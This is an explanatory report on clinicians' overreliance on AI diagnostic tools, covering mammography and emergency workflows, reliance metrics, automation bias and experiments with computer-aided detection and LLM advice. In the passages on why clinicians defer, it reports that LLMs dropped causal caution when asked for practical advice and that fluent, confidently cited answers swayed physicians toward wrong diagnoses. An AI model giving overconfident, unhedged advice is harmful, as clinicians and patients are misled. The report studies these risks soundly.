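# Overreliance on AI Diagnostic Tools and Correlated Misdiagnosis Across Hospitals

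## How AI tools take part in a diagnosis

An AI diagnostic tool is software that uses a trained model to mark, score, rank or name possible disease for a clinician. Instead of writing the model's rules by hand, developers fit it to many past cases, such as mammograms from women whose later health they know, until its output matches the outcomes well enough. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious spots on an image or live video. Risk models calculate a score from the electronic health record, the hospital's ongoing record of a patient's vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and notes. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind ChatGPT, are trained on text and answer clinical questions in prose. A few products return a result without a clinician reading the image, but in most uses a clinician makes the diagnosis with the tool's output in view.

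### One mammogram and one emergency patient

A woman of 55 without symptoms attends breast screening. A radiographer takes four X-ray images, two of each breast, and sends them to an image archive, where they wait in a queue. A radiologist compares them with images from earlier years and decides whether to recall her for more tests. Most women get the all-clear at this point. A woman who is recalled has more images and an ultrasound, and perhaps a biopsy, in which a doctor takes a small piece of tissue with a needle. A pathologist examines the tissue under a microscope and determines whether it is cancer. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, a practice called double reading, and a third reader or a joint discussion resolves disagreements. In the United States, usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

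A tool can enter this sequence at several points. Before anyone opens the images, it can score each examination, and the department can use the scores to move likely cancers to the front of the queue or to send low-scoring examinations to one radiologist instead of two. During the reading, CAD can mark suspicious areas. The tool can also serve as the second reader, in which case another human reads the images only if it disagrees with the first radiologist. The consequences of a mistake depend on the tool's role. If it only sorts the queue, a cancer with a low score waits longer, but a radiologist still reads the images in full. The same low score removes a human check if the tool is the second reader.

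The emergency patient's route is less orderly. A man of 70 arrives breathless, with chest pain. A triage nurse measures his pulse, blood pressure, temperature and oxygen level and decides how urgently he needs a doctor. As these values reach the health record, a risk model may recalculate his chance of getting worse in the next few hours and send an alert if the score is high. The doctor takes a history, examines him, and orders blood tests, a heart tracing and a CT scan of the chest. Another tool may search the scan for a blood clot in the lung and move it up the radiologist's list. Some tools alert the treating team directly. In *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and Youn (2026) point out that emergency physicians or neurologists may be the main people acting on a tool that regulators file under radiology. Meanwhile, the doctor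 may type the findings into an LLM product and ask what else could explain them.

By evening the man has a working diagnosis, which the ward team may revise over the following days. Three tools from three suppliers could have influenced the diagnosis, though the doctor may have deliberately consulted only one of them.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the threshold

A CAD or risk tool usually outputs a number, say from 0 to 100. The manufacturer or the hospital must choose the decision threshold, the score at which the tool flags a patient. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the tool does not flag. Moving the threshold improves one and worsens the other.

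Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women, 60 of whom have breast cancer. The figures below are invented round numbers for one model at two thresholds.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 90% |
| Specificity | 95% | 90% |
| Cancers flagged | 48 | 54 |
| Cancers missed | 12 | 6 |
| Healthy women flagged | 497 | 994 |
| Share of flagged women who have cancer | 9% | 5% |

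With the same model, lowering the threshold finds six more cancers and adds 497 false alarms. The better setting depends on how one weighs missing a cancer against recalling a healthy woman, and a manufacturer and a hospital may weigh these differently.

Because the disease is rare, most flags are false even from a good tool. In the table, 497 of the 545 women flagged at the higher threshold are healthy, so a radiologist doing the job properly will overrule most flags. Of the 9,455 women without a flag, only 12 have cancer, about one in 790, so a radiologist who treats the absence of a flag as an all-clear will be right for months before the first mistake.

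Suppose the programme in the same example uses double reading and follows up every woman whom either radiologist flags. The first radiologist has 80% sensitivity and finds 48 of the 60 cancers. If the second radiologist finds 8 of the 12 cancers that the first one missed, the pair finds 56. If the second radiologist misses the same 12, the pair still finds only 48. The value of a second reader, whether a person or software, therefore depends on how much the two readers' errors overlap as well as on how good each reader is. The pair also produces more false alarms than one reader would, so programmes add a third opinion before they recall anyone.

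### How often clinicians are wrong without AI

Any error rate for an AI tool, or for a clinician using one, needs to be compared with a human baseline, but there is no single good baseline. *The economics of diagnostic safety*, a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development by Slawomirski, Kelly and colleagues, estimates that up to 15% of diagnoses are inaccurate, delayed or wrong. It puts the direct cost of missed, mistaken and excessive diagnosis at 17.5% of health spending. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* cites earlier studies with error rates of 5–13% among outpatients and 5–23% among inpatients. Many of those studies looked at high-risk groups, such as intensive care patients or people who died in hospital, so their rates may not apply to an ordinary ward.

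The best-known figures for emergency departments come from *Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department*, a review by Newman-Toker, Peterson and colleagues for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. According to Springston's *Several Groups ‘Deeply Concerned’ About AHRQ’s ED Diagnostics Report*, the review estimated that clinicians misdiagnose 7.4 million patients in 130 million yearly visits, or 5.7%. It estimated that misdiagnosis leads to an adverse event in about 2% of visits and to serious harm in 0.3%. Emergency medicine organisations objected in a joint letter that the conclusions were misleading and incomplete. They had some reason to be wary, since according to *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, the overall estimates extrapolate from four small studies, all from outside the United States.

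Diagnostic error is hard to measure partly because it is hard to define. A doctor can reach a wrong diagnosis through faulty reasoning, because a test was unavailable, or because the disease was indistinguishable from another at the time. *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*, a study at a Swiss hospital, therefore avoids the word "error" and measures discrepancy, which is easier to observe. Clinicians probably get roughly one in twenty to one in seven diagnoses wrong or late, and the rate varies widely by setting. These rates cover whole episodes of care, so they are of little use for estimating how many cancers a radiologist misses on a given set of images. An experiment that measures those misses needs its own comparison group.

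### How widely clinicians use the tools

The most complete public record of AI diagnostic tools is the list kept by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must authorise medical devices before companies sell them. The agency updated the list on September 4, 2026, according to its *CDRH New* page. Mesko, in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 devices that month, 1,230 of them in radiology. Lee and Youn analysed the 1,430 authorisations up to the end of 2025 and found that the average rose from two a year between 1995 and 2015 to 264 a year between 2023 and 2025. Radiology's share peaked at 85.5% in 2020–2022 and then fell to 77.5%.

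These totals include AI devices that do not diagnose anything, and they can count an updated version of an old device as a new entry. About 96% of the entries came through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, generally without a new clinical trial. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports registered trials for 0.3% of cleared radiology tools. Lee and Youn also stress that authorisation does not mean adoption, so a device on the list may be in use at many hospitals or at none.

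No device on the list uses an LLM. Clinicians can still use LLM products, because the FDA regulates only some of the software in a hospital. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device, including software that makes recommendations to a professional who can independently review the basis for them. The exemption assumes that the professional reviews that basis, or at least could.

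Use of these products has grown fast. The largest study so far, published in October 2026, covers 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners on OpenEvidence, an AI platform for clinical questions. Monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. About 38 million of the 270 million queries (13.9%) were about diagnosis. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a commentary on the French-language site iamedicale.org, adds that 35% to 88% of questions, depending on the specialty, fell outside the doctor's own field, where a wrong answer is hardest to spot. It also notes that three of the study's authors work for the company and that the study did not measure whether the answers were correct.

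Surveys show more modest use of AI for diagnosis in particular. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of physicians used at least one AI application in their practice. (The association's headline figure of 81% includes those who were unsure what their practice offered.) Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024, while 39% used it to summarise research and standards of care. These uses can overlap, since a doctor who looks up the causes of a symptom may be working on a diagnosis. Bagla (2026) found that two-thirds of hospitalists, the doctors who look after inpatients, had taken up AI without institutional oversight, though most used it in under a quarter of their encounters.

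In a 2024 survey by the ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI inside the health record, up from 66% a year earlier. Predictive AI includes scheduling and billing tools, but around 92% of those hospitals used it to predict inpatients' risks or likely course. It was more common in hospitals that belonged to a larger system (86%) than in independent ones (37%). By 2024, 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI, the family that includes LLMs, in the health record, and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*.

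### Who supplies them

Supply is most concentrated in the health record. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 80% got at least some of it from the company that sells them their record system, and, as Healthcare Dive reported from an earlier survey, only 61% had tested their models' accuracy on their own patients. ONC counts 1,951 of 4,058 hospitals, or 48%, with at least one product from Epic Systems in 2024, against 999 for Oracle Health and 716 for MEDITECH. Hospitals may report several vendors, so these counts overlap. The research firm KLAS instead estimates who supplies the main record system. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic grows EHR footprint among small health systems* gives its shares for 2025:

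| Vendor | Share of acute care hospitals |
|---|---|
| Epic | 43.7% |
| Oracle Health | 21.9% |
| MEDITECH | 14.7% |

Epic has a larger share of hospital beds (56.9%) than of hospitals because its customers tend to be large. KLAS had to work out Oracle's new contracts without the company's help, and its report, *Uncertainty on Multiple Fronts Slowed EHR Purchases*, calls the data "directionally correct". Both sources still put Epic's software in nearly half of American hospitals. That share is only a rough upper limit on how far one vendor's model could spread, since two Epic hospitals may switch on different models or choose different thresholds. No official count shows how many hospitals run any particular model.

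The evidence is weaker for imaging. RT Medical's *FDA reveals the top 10 radiology AI vendors* credits GE HealthCare with 130 authorisations, Siemens Healthineers with 95 and Philips with 58, together 19% of the 1,524 total in early 2026. But AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes an analysis in which the top 13 of 740 companies hold only 17.3% of authorisations. The top three should not have a larger share than the top 13, so the two counts probably treat subsidiaries differently. Lee and Youn's count of 576 manufacturers in the same list also suggests this. Neither count measures market share. The FDA does not track installations, and no official figure shows how many hospitals use a given imaging tool or how doctors' LLM use divides among products.

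This way of working creates two risks. The first is overreliance, in which a clinician accepts output from the tool that they could and should have rejected. The second is shared error, in which a tool used at many hospitals fails on the same kind of patient at all of them. Where clinicians also over-rely on the tool, nobody corrects the mistake.

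## What overreliance is and why clinicians defer

A doctor who over-relies on a tool and a doctor who uses it well can agree with it equally often. Suppose a tool is right in 95 of 100 cases. One doctor overrules it in the five cases where it is wrong and gets all 100 right. Another overrules it in five cases where it is right and accepts its five mistakes, so ten diagnoses are wrong. Both agree with the tool 95% of the time. A useful definition of overreliance therefore has to include whether the tool was right and whether the doctor would have been right without it.

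### Measuring reliance by outcome

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, built a measure on this idea. A participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, and answers again. The measure leaves out cases in which the first answer and the advice match, since nobody can tell whether a doctor who suspected pneumonia, read "pneumonia" and wrote down pneumonia was relying on the tool. The remaining cases yield two rates:

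- Relative AI reliance is the share of one's own errors that one corrects after right advice.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of one's own right answers that one keeps against wrong advice.

Low relative self-reliance indicates overreliance, while low relative AI reliance indicates under-reliance, the rejection of good advice. A participant who always follows the advice scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and one who never follows it scores the reverse.

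Neither rate means much alone. Someone who accepts 30% of all advice, regardless of its quality, will correct 30% of their errors and keep 70% of their right answers. These rates add up to 100%, and only a higher sum shows any ability to tell right advice from wrong. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 200 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice that was right half the time. Those who saw no explanations corrected 29.6% of their errors and kept 71.9% of their right answers. The researchers took the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the two rates add up to only 101.5%, so the participants may simply have preferred their first answers.

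Physicians did better in a study from August 2026. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recruited 46 physicians who worked in dermatology, from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, an LLM system that retrieves passages from guidelines and a textbook and cites them. The physicians marked whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts give this breakdown:

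| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end | Wrong in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 | 61 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 | 17 |
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 | 44 |

The physicians corrected 110 errors and lost 23 right answers. CORA was wrong in 17 of those 23 cases. In the other six, the physician dropped a right answer that CORA had also given, so advice cannot be the only reason physicians changed their minds. Relative AI reliance, the share of cases in which a physician who was initially wrong switched to CORA's right answer, was 64.3% (110 of 171). Relative self-reliance, the share in which a physician who was initially right kept that answer when CORA was wrong, was 64.6% (31 of 48). The two rates add up to 129%. They would add up to 100% if physicians followed good and bad advice equally often, so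 the physicians had some ability to tell the two apart. The failure rates were about the same, but because CORA was seldom wrong, physicians rejected good advice 61 times and gave up a right answer after bad advice only 17 times.

Physicians adopted CORA's answer more often when its citations seemed to support it. When CORA was wrong, physicians kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if they judged that no passage supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) if at least one passage seemed to. Apparent support also raised the uptake of right advice from 34% to 76.9%. Physicians therefore gave up their own answer at fairly similar rates whether an answer that looked well sourced was right (77%) or wrong (65%). Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence needed to settle the question.

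The figures on wrong advice are based on 48 decisions, and the 95% confidence interval around the 34.8% runs from 17% to 53%. The researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who found the answer persuasive may have rated its sources more generously. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without help, so part of the gain in accuracy may have come from reconsidering alone.

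### Automation bias, complacency, anchoring and under-reliance

Overreliance describes what happened in a case. One tendency that can produce it is automation bias, in which people favour automated output over their own evidence. This bias leads to errors of commission and errors of omission.

In an error of commission, the clinician acts on wrong output. For example, a tool marks a nonexistent clot on a breathless man's CT scan, and the doctor starts a blood thinner. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the tool gave no warning. *Deciding with the machine*, a paper on nursing, describes a novice who delays reporting a patient's subtle decline because the system "did not flag anything". *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating decision support, uses the term "AI Omission Trust" for the habit of treating a missing alert or a low score as reassurance.

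Errors of omission are harder to study. The two reliance rates compare a clinician's first answer with the final one, but a nurse who never examined the patient because no alert came has no first answer. Experiments that require everyone to give an opinion before seeing the output also remove much of the opportunity for this error.

Complacency is a failure to monitor, in which the clinician stops looking for contrary evidence. A clinician with automation bias may see that evidence but give it too little weight. Both may miss the same tumour, but a clearer display of the evidence can help only a clinician who looks at it.

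Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure or diagnosis a person sees. A referral letter can anchor a doctor just as a tool can. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023), a review of research on AI explanations, notes that explanations can anchor people who see them before forming their own view. The physicians using CORA answered before seeing its advice, so anchoring on that advice cannot explain why they gave up 17 correct answers. If anything, anchoring on their own first answers would have made them less likely to switch.

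AI advice can also reinforce a mistake that the clinician has already made. *What's the Difference?* (Mentzou et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour in a sample. When the AI's figure matched a pathologist's own wrong estimate, it reinforced the error, which the experimenters called false confirmation. The two reliance rates exclude such cases. The dermatology study had 44 of them, and none ended in a correct answer, although nobody knows how many the physicians would have corrected without the advice.

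Some of what looks like automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as AI output. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whether or not it was labelled as AI output.

Under-reliance is just as familiar on a ward. In another scene from *Deciding with the machine*, a nurse receives her third sepsis alert of the night for patients who seem stable when she examines them. After weeks of false alarms, she dismisses it by reflex. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists also gave AI predictions too little weight, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average.

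Reducing under-reliance does not necessarily change overreliance much. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared a model that showed its use of outside tools with a version that did not use them. The rate at which physicians distrusted correct output fell from 52.9% without tool use to 4.6% with it, while the rate at which they trusted incorrect output fell only from 27.4% to 23.9%. These figures come from physicians' rankings of outputs, not from treatment decisions, and the 4.6% represents five cases.

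### When the tool is usually right and wrong today

Fok and Weld argue that overreliance should be judged by whether the person had reason to expect the AI to do better, rather than by whether its advice turned out to be wrong. If every accepted mistake counted as overreliance, a doctor who followed a tool that is right 95% of the time would have over-relied whenever it was wrong. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applications with identical details and identical AI advice, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcome, following the advice would be appropriate for one application and inappropriate for the other, although nobody could have told them apart. By Fok and Weld's standard, someone who is right 60% of the time should defer to a system that is right 99.999% of the time, even when the system is wrong.

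For a particular patient, one can work out what the doctor had reason to expect. Take 1,000 patients like the breathless man, and suppose that 200 of them have a clot in the lung. The tool's sensitivity and specificity are both 95%. It misses 10 of the 200 clots and correctly leaves 760 of the other 800 patients unflagged, so 10 of the 770 unflagged patients have a clot. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same result:

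P(clot | no flag) = (0.20 × 0.05) / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.013, or 1.3%

Suppose also that the department stops looking for a clot once the risk falls below 2%. If the doctor has no other information and can't get any in reasonable time, accepting the tool's output is sensible, and the man with the missed clot is one of the unlucky 10. Further information can change this. The figures below are also invented.

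| What the doctor knows | Chance of a clot |
|---|---|
| Patients like this one, before the scan | 20% |
| The tool has not flagged the scan | 1.3% |
| No flag, but the scan is blurred, and the tool finds only half of clots on blurred scans | 11.6% |
| No flag, but the doctor sees a suspicious gap in the dye inside an artery | 34% |

The last row assumes that the doctor sees such a gap in 80% of patients with a clot and 2% of those without. Among the unflagged patients, the doctor would see a gap in 8 of the 10 with a clot and about 15 of the 760 without, so roughly one in three of those with a visible gap has a clot. A doctor who sees the gap and still accepts the tool's output is over-relying. So is a doctor who skips a ten-second look that the job required and that would have revealed the gap, because the definition covers what the clinician could and should have known.

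Clinicians have less reason to accept a flag when the disease is rare, as in the mammogram example. If only 1% of the scanned patients had a clot, about one in six of this tool's flags would be correct.

The 34% also holds only if the doctor's and the tool's mistakes are independent. If the tool tends to miss small clots that people miss too, the doctor might see a gap in only 3 of the 10 missed cases, and the chance of a clot when a gap is visible would drop to about 16%. Seeing no gap would also be less reassuring. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists treated their own information and the AI's prediction as independent when they were not. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows with a mathematical model that this mistake can make informative advice worse than no advice, which cannot happen to someone who accounts for the overlap correctly.

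A clinician can correct a tool's error only if there is some sign that the tool may be wrong. Schemmer and colleagues therefore distinguish random errors from systematic ones. If all of a tool's errors were random, the best policy would be to always follow either the clinician or the tool, whichever is right more often. Judging case by case helps only if the errors have a pattern that the clinician can recognise, such as being more common on blurred scans.

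*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to whole experiments. The researchers measure how often people choose the AI's answer when it differs from their own, and compare this with how often an ideal Bayesian reasoner with the same information would. People over-rely if they choose the AI's answer more often than the ideal reasoner would. They can also choose it as often as the ideal reasoner would but in the wrong cases, and the framework counts that loss separately.

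By this standard, the physicians in the dermatology study probably under-relied on CORA on average, even though they lost 17 right answers to wrong advice. In 219 decisions, either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both. CORA was right in 171 of them (78%), so physicians who always switched to its answer would have got 171 right. The actual physicians got 141 right. Even when no passage seemed to support CORA's answer, it was right in 50 of 75 cases. The physicians received no feedback during the session, so they had little chance to learn how accurate CORA was. But if they had always switched, they would have lost all 48 of the right answers they held against wrong advice, which could be worse overall if those mistakes were the more harmful ones.

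When a clinician abandons a right answer after wrong AI advice, that is good evidence of overreliance but not proof, since the first answer may have been a lucky guess. Researchers have not agreed on a single measure of overreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the existing measures, finds limited research on whether they are valid across different fields.

### Why clinicians defer

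The most influential explanation is limited attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on people working with automated systems and found complacency when people had several tasks at once and the manual tasks competed with the automated one for attention. Checking a tool that is nearly always right seldom finds an error, so people give their attention to work that seems to need it more. When the tool fails, they may miss contrary evidence even if it is on the screen. The paper also explains automation bias through attention and combines it with complacency in one model.

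Workload probably affects deference, but the effort of checking a particular answer may matter as much. If attention is the cause, a heavier workload should make deference worse. *MDEF-AI* lists time pressure and mental load among the conditions that increase automation bias, and *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* reports the same concern about opaque tools. However, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites research that found automation bias even in people with only one task, and more of it when the output was harder to check. In the pathology experiment that Mentzou and colleagues describe, time pressure weakened false confirmation. The physicians using CORA also gave up correct answers after reading the sources, although they had no ward to run during the session.

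Fok and Weld argue that an AI's explanations help only if they let a person verify the answer. If an AI draws a path through a maze, anyone can trace it and see whether it reaches the exit. If an AI highlights the words that influenced its verdict on a film review, the reader learns something about the AI but still has to judge the whole review. Fok and Weld listed 29 experimental tasks. Explanations clearly helped people and AI together do better than either alone in only five of them, and in all five the explanation let people check the answer. Most explanations in medicine don't allow this kind of check. A citation could allow it if the cited passage contained the deciding fact, but a clinician can mistake a passage that is merely on the same topic for one that contains that fact.

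People may find an explanation persuasive even when nobody can verify it. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people followed correct advice more often when explanations included examples than when they only pointed to important features. People also resisted wrong advice less often when given explanations with examples than when given no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a weaker version of this pattern. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, but their effect on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between correct and wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

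LLMs may add to the problem because they write fluently and confidently. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which people believed long, plausible explanations without examining their logic. LLMs may also leave out the doubts that would prompt a check. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four LLMs business data that showed a correlation but could not establish a cause. The models avoided making a causal claim in 92–100% of responses when asked for academic scrutiny, but in only 7–18% when asked for practical advice on the same data. Clinicians usually ask practical questions, but the study used business scenarios, and nobody in it acted on the answers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent language increases automation bias, but none of the studies it found had tested this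 directly.

Clinicians may also defer to a tool because it has learned from more cases than they will ever see, or because they fear the legal consequences of overruling it. But in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people use AI recommendations, participants kept giving weight to their own first assessments even though the AI was often more accurate. The same clinician can therefore reject good advice when confident and accept bad advice when unsure, so a general warning to trust the tool less could reduce the second error but increase the first.

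The tool's past success is the most reasonable of these causes, since a good record is evidence that the next answer will be right. But a short record is weak evidence. A tool that errs in one case in 20 has a 36% chance of getting 20 cases in a row right. The record also depends on how often clinicians check for mistakes. A clinician who checks every case will find most of the errors a person can detect. If they later check only one case in ten, they will find about a tenth as many and may conclude that the tool has become more reliable.

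## What happens when the tool misreads an image

Overreliance is easier to measure in imaging than in most of medicine because a biopsy or a later scan usually shows whether the disease was present. In a typical experiment, researchers collect cases with known outcomes, including some a tool gets wrong. They show the cases to readers (the radiologists, pathologists and other staff who interpret images) and compare the decisions readers make when using the tool with those they make without it.

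### Early computer-aided detection

The FDA approved R2 ImageChecker, an early computer-aided detection product for mammography, in 1998. Its sensitivity was about 90% in early evaluations, but it placed an average of two marks per case. In a British trial, 50 readers interpreted 180 mammograms, 60 of them from women with cancer, once with the software and once without. On average, the software did not significantly change their sensitivity or specificity.

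Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, studied what readers do when the software misses a cancer. They needed this data to model how reliable a reader and the software are together, but the trial had only about 16 such misses. They assembled a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. The software had missed 20 of the cancers, marking only the wrong places in 11 and nothing in nine. Twenty readers from the trial read this set with CAD, without being told that the software would miss far more cancers than before.

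These readers recalled 52% of the women with cancer, compared with 76% for readers using CAD in the trial. The new cancers might have been harder to see, so the researchers showed the same cases to 19 other readers without CAD. This second group recalled 68%. The table gives the share of correct decisions for each type of CAD output, which the second group never saw.

| Type of case | 20 readers with CAD | 19 readers without CAD |
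|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, with marks | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks | 94% | 88% |

Six senior readers then looked at the cancers again, knowing where each one was. Their answers suggested that six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Excluding those six cancers, readers with CAD still found only 33% of the unmarked cancers, while readers without it found 54%.

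The missing marks probably did mislead the readers with CAD. They did worse than the readers without it by 25 percentage points on unmarked cancers but by only nine on correctly marked ones, and the smaller difference could be due to chance. The group with CAD also had twice as many radiologists (12 against six), which should have helped it. However, the researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. The readers with CAD may also have been less inclined to recall anyone, since they did worse even on correctly marked cancers and better on healthy women, and that would explain part of the gap.

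Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways this could happen. A reader who sees no marks may stop searching too early, or may notice something ambiguous and take the missing mark as evidence that it is harmless. The software was not designed to rule out cancer in this way, but the inference is reasonable. Each set of 60 cases in the original trial had only one or two unmarked cancers and 6 to 11 unmarked healthy cases. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers. The readers had learned what a missing mark meant when unmarked cancers were rarer, and some did not notice the change. Of the ten who answered a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the software had missed the same share of cancers as before.

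The absence of an average effect in the original trial could also hide gains and losses that cancel out. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, reanalysed its data to find out. They defined the difficulty of a cancer as the share of readers who missed it without CAD. For each reader, they calculated

discriminating ability = sensitivity + specificity − 1

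A reader who recalls healthy women as often as women with cancer scores 0, and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. The researchers then estimated how likely a reader of a given ability was to recall a cancer of a given difficulty, with and without CAD, and took the difference.

With computer-aided detection (CAD), the 44 less discriminating readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). The six most discriminating readers found 40% of the 15 difficult cancers without CAD and 14.5 percentage points fewer with it (3.4 to 25.7). The software had correctly marked 37 of the easier cancers but only four of the difficult ones.

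The finding about the best readers is tentative. The researchers chose the cut-offs after seeing where the effects were, and the 14.5-point loss is based on about 90 readings. Some of the top six may also have been lucky when they read without CAD, in which case they would have done worse the second time anyway. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because discriminating ability and sensitivity were only weakly related.

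In routine practice, the clearest harm from CAD was more false alarms. A 2007 study by Fenton and colleagues, described in Patient Care's *Computer-Aided Reading of Mammograms Crashes*, covered 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three US states. At the seven facilities that started using CAD during the study, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, so false alarms rose from 98 to 128 per 1,000 healthy women. Biopsies increased by about 20%, and the researchers considered the clinical benefit uncertain. The facilities chose whether to adopt CAD, and the study covered their first years with it, when readers may not yet have learned which marks to ignore.

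According to the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026), later studies of hundreds of thousands of women also failed to show the expected benefit. By then, CAD was in wide use in the United States. These average results cannot show how often a missing mark led a reader to overlook a cancer, because nobody knows what the same reader would have decided without the software.

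### Wrong ratings and false marks

Current tools often rate a whole image as well as marking spots on it, so a reader can copy the tool's conclusion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly produced by a new AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers had made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

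| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's news report *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*.

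The experiment included no readings without AI suggestions, so the 60-point drop among inexperienced radiologists combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. For example, if they would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 points and right suggestions raised it by 20. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study of mammography, reported similar figures. Radiologists were correct 78% of the time with a right suggestion and incorrect 72% of the time with a wrong one. Unlike Dratsch and colleagues, the researchers found no significant difference by experience.

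AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) describes another experiment led by Pesapane, this one with unaided readings. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with an AI tool, and then with the tool plus heatmaps (coloured overlays showing which areas influenced its rating). At least a month passed between sessions. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the tool's ratings by one category. When radiologists saw the shifted rating before forming their own view, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they saw it afterwards, they abandoned a correct first impression in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%).

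The two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Some radiologists who saw the rating first might have chosen the wrong category anyway, whereas those who saw it second had already chosen the right one. With heatmaps, both figures fell by about half, to 17.8% and 17.2%. But the heatmap readings seem to have come last, when the radiologists had already seen each mammogram twice, so familiarity could explain part of the improvement. The interface in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment also had a heatmap, which did not prevent large errors.

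*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) examined real errors made by a commercial tool, unlike the two experiments above, which used planted ones. Cerebral aneurysms are bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. Nine radiologists examined 20 scans with and without the tool, at least four weeks apart. In ten of the scans, the tool had marked a harmless feature, such as a loop in a vessel, as an aneurysm.

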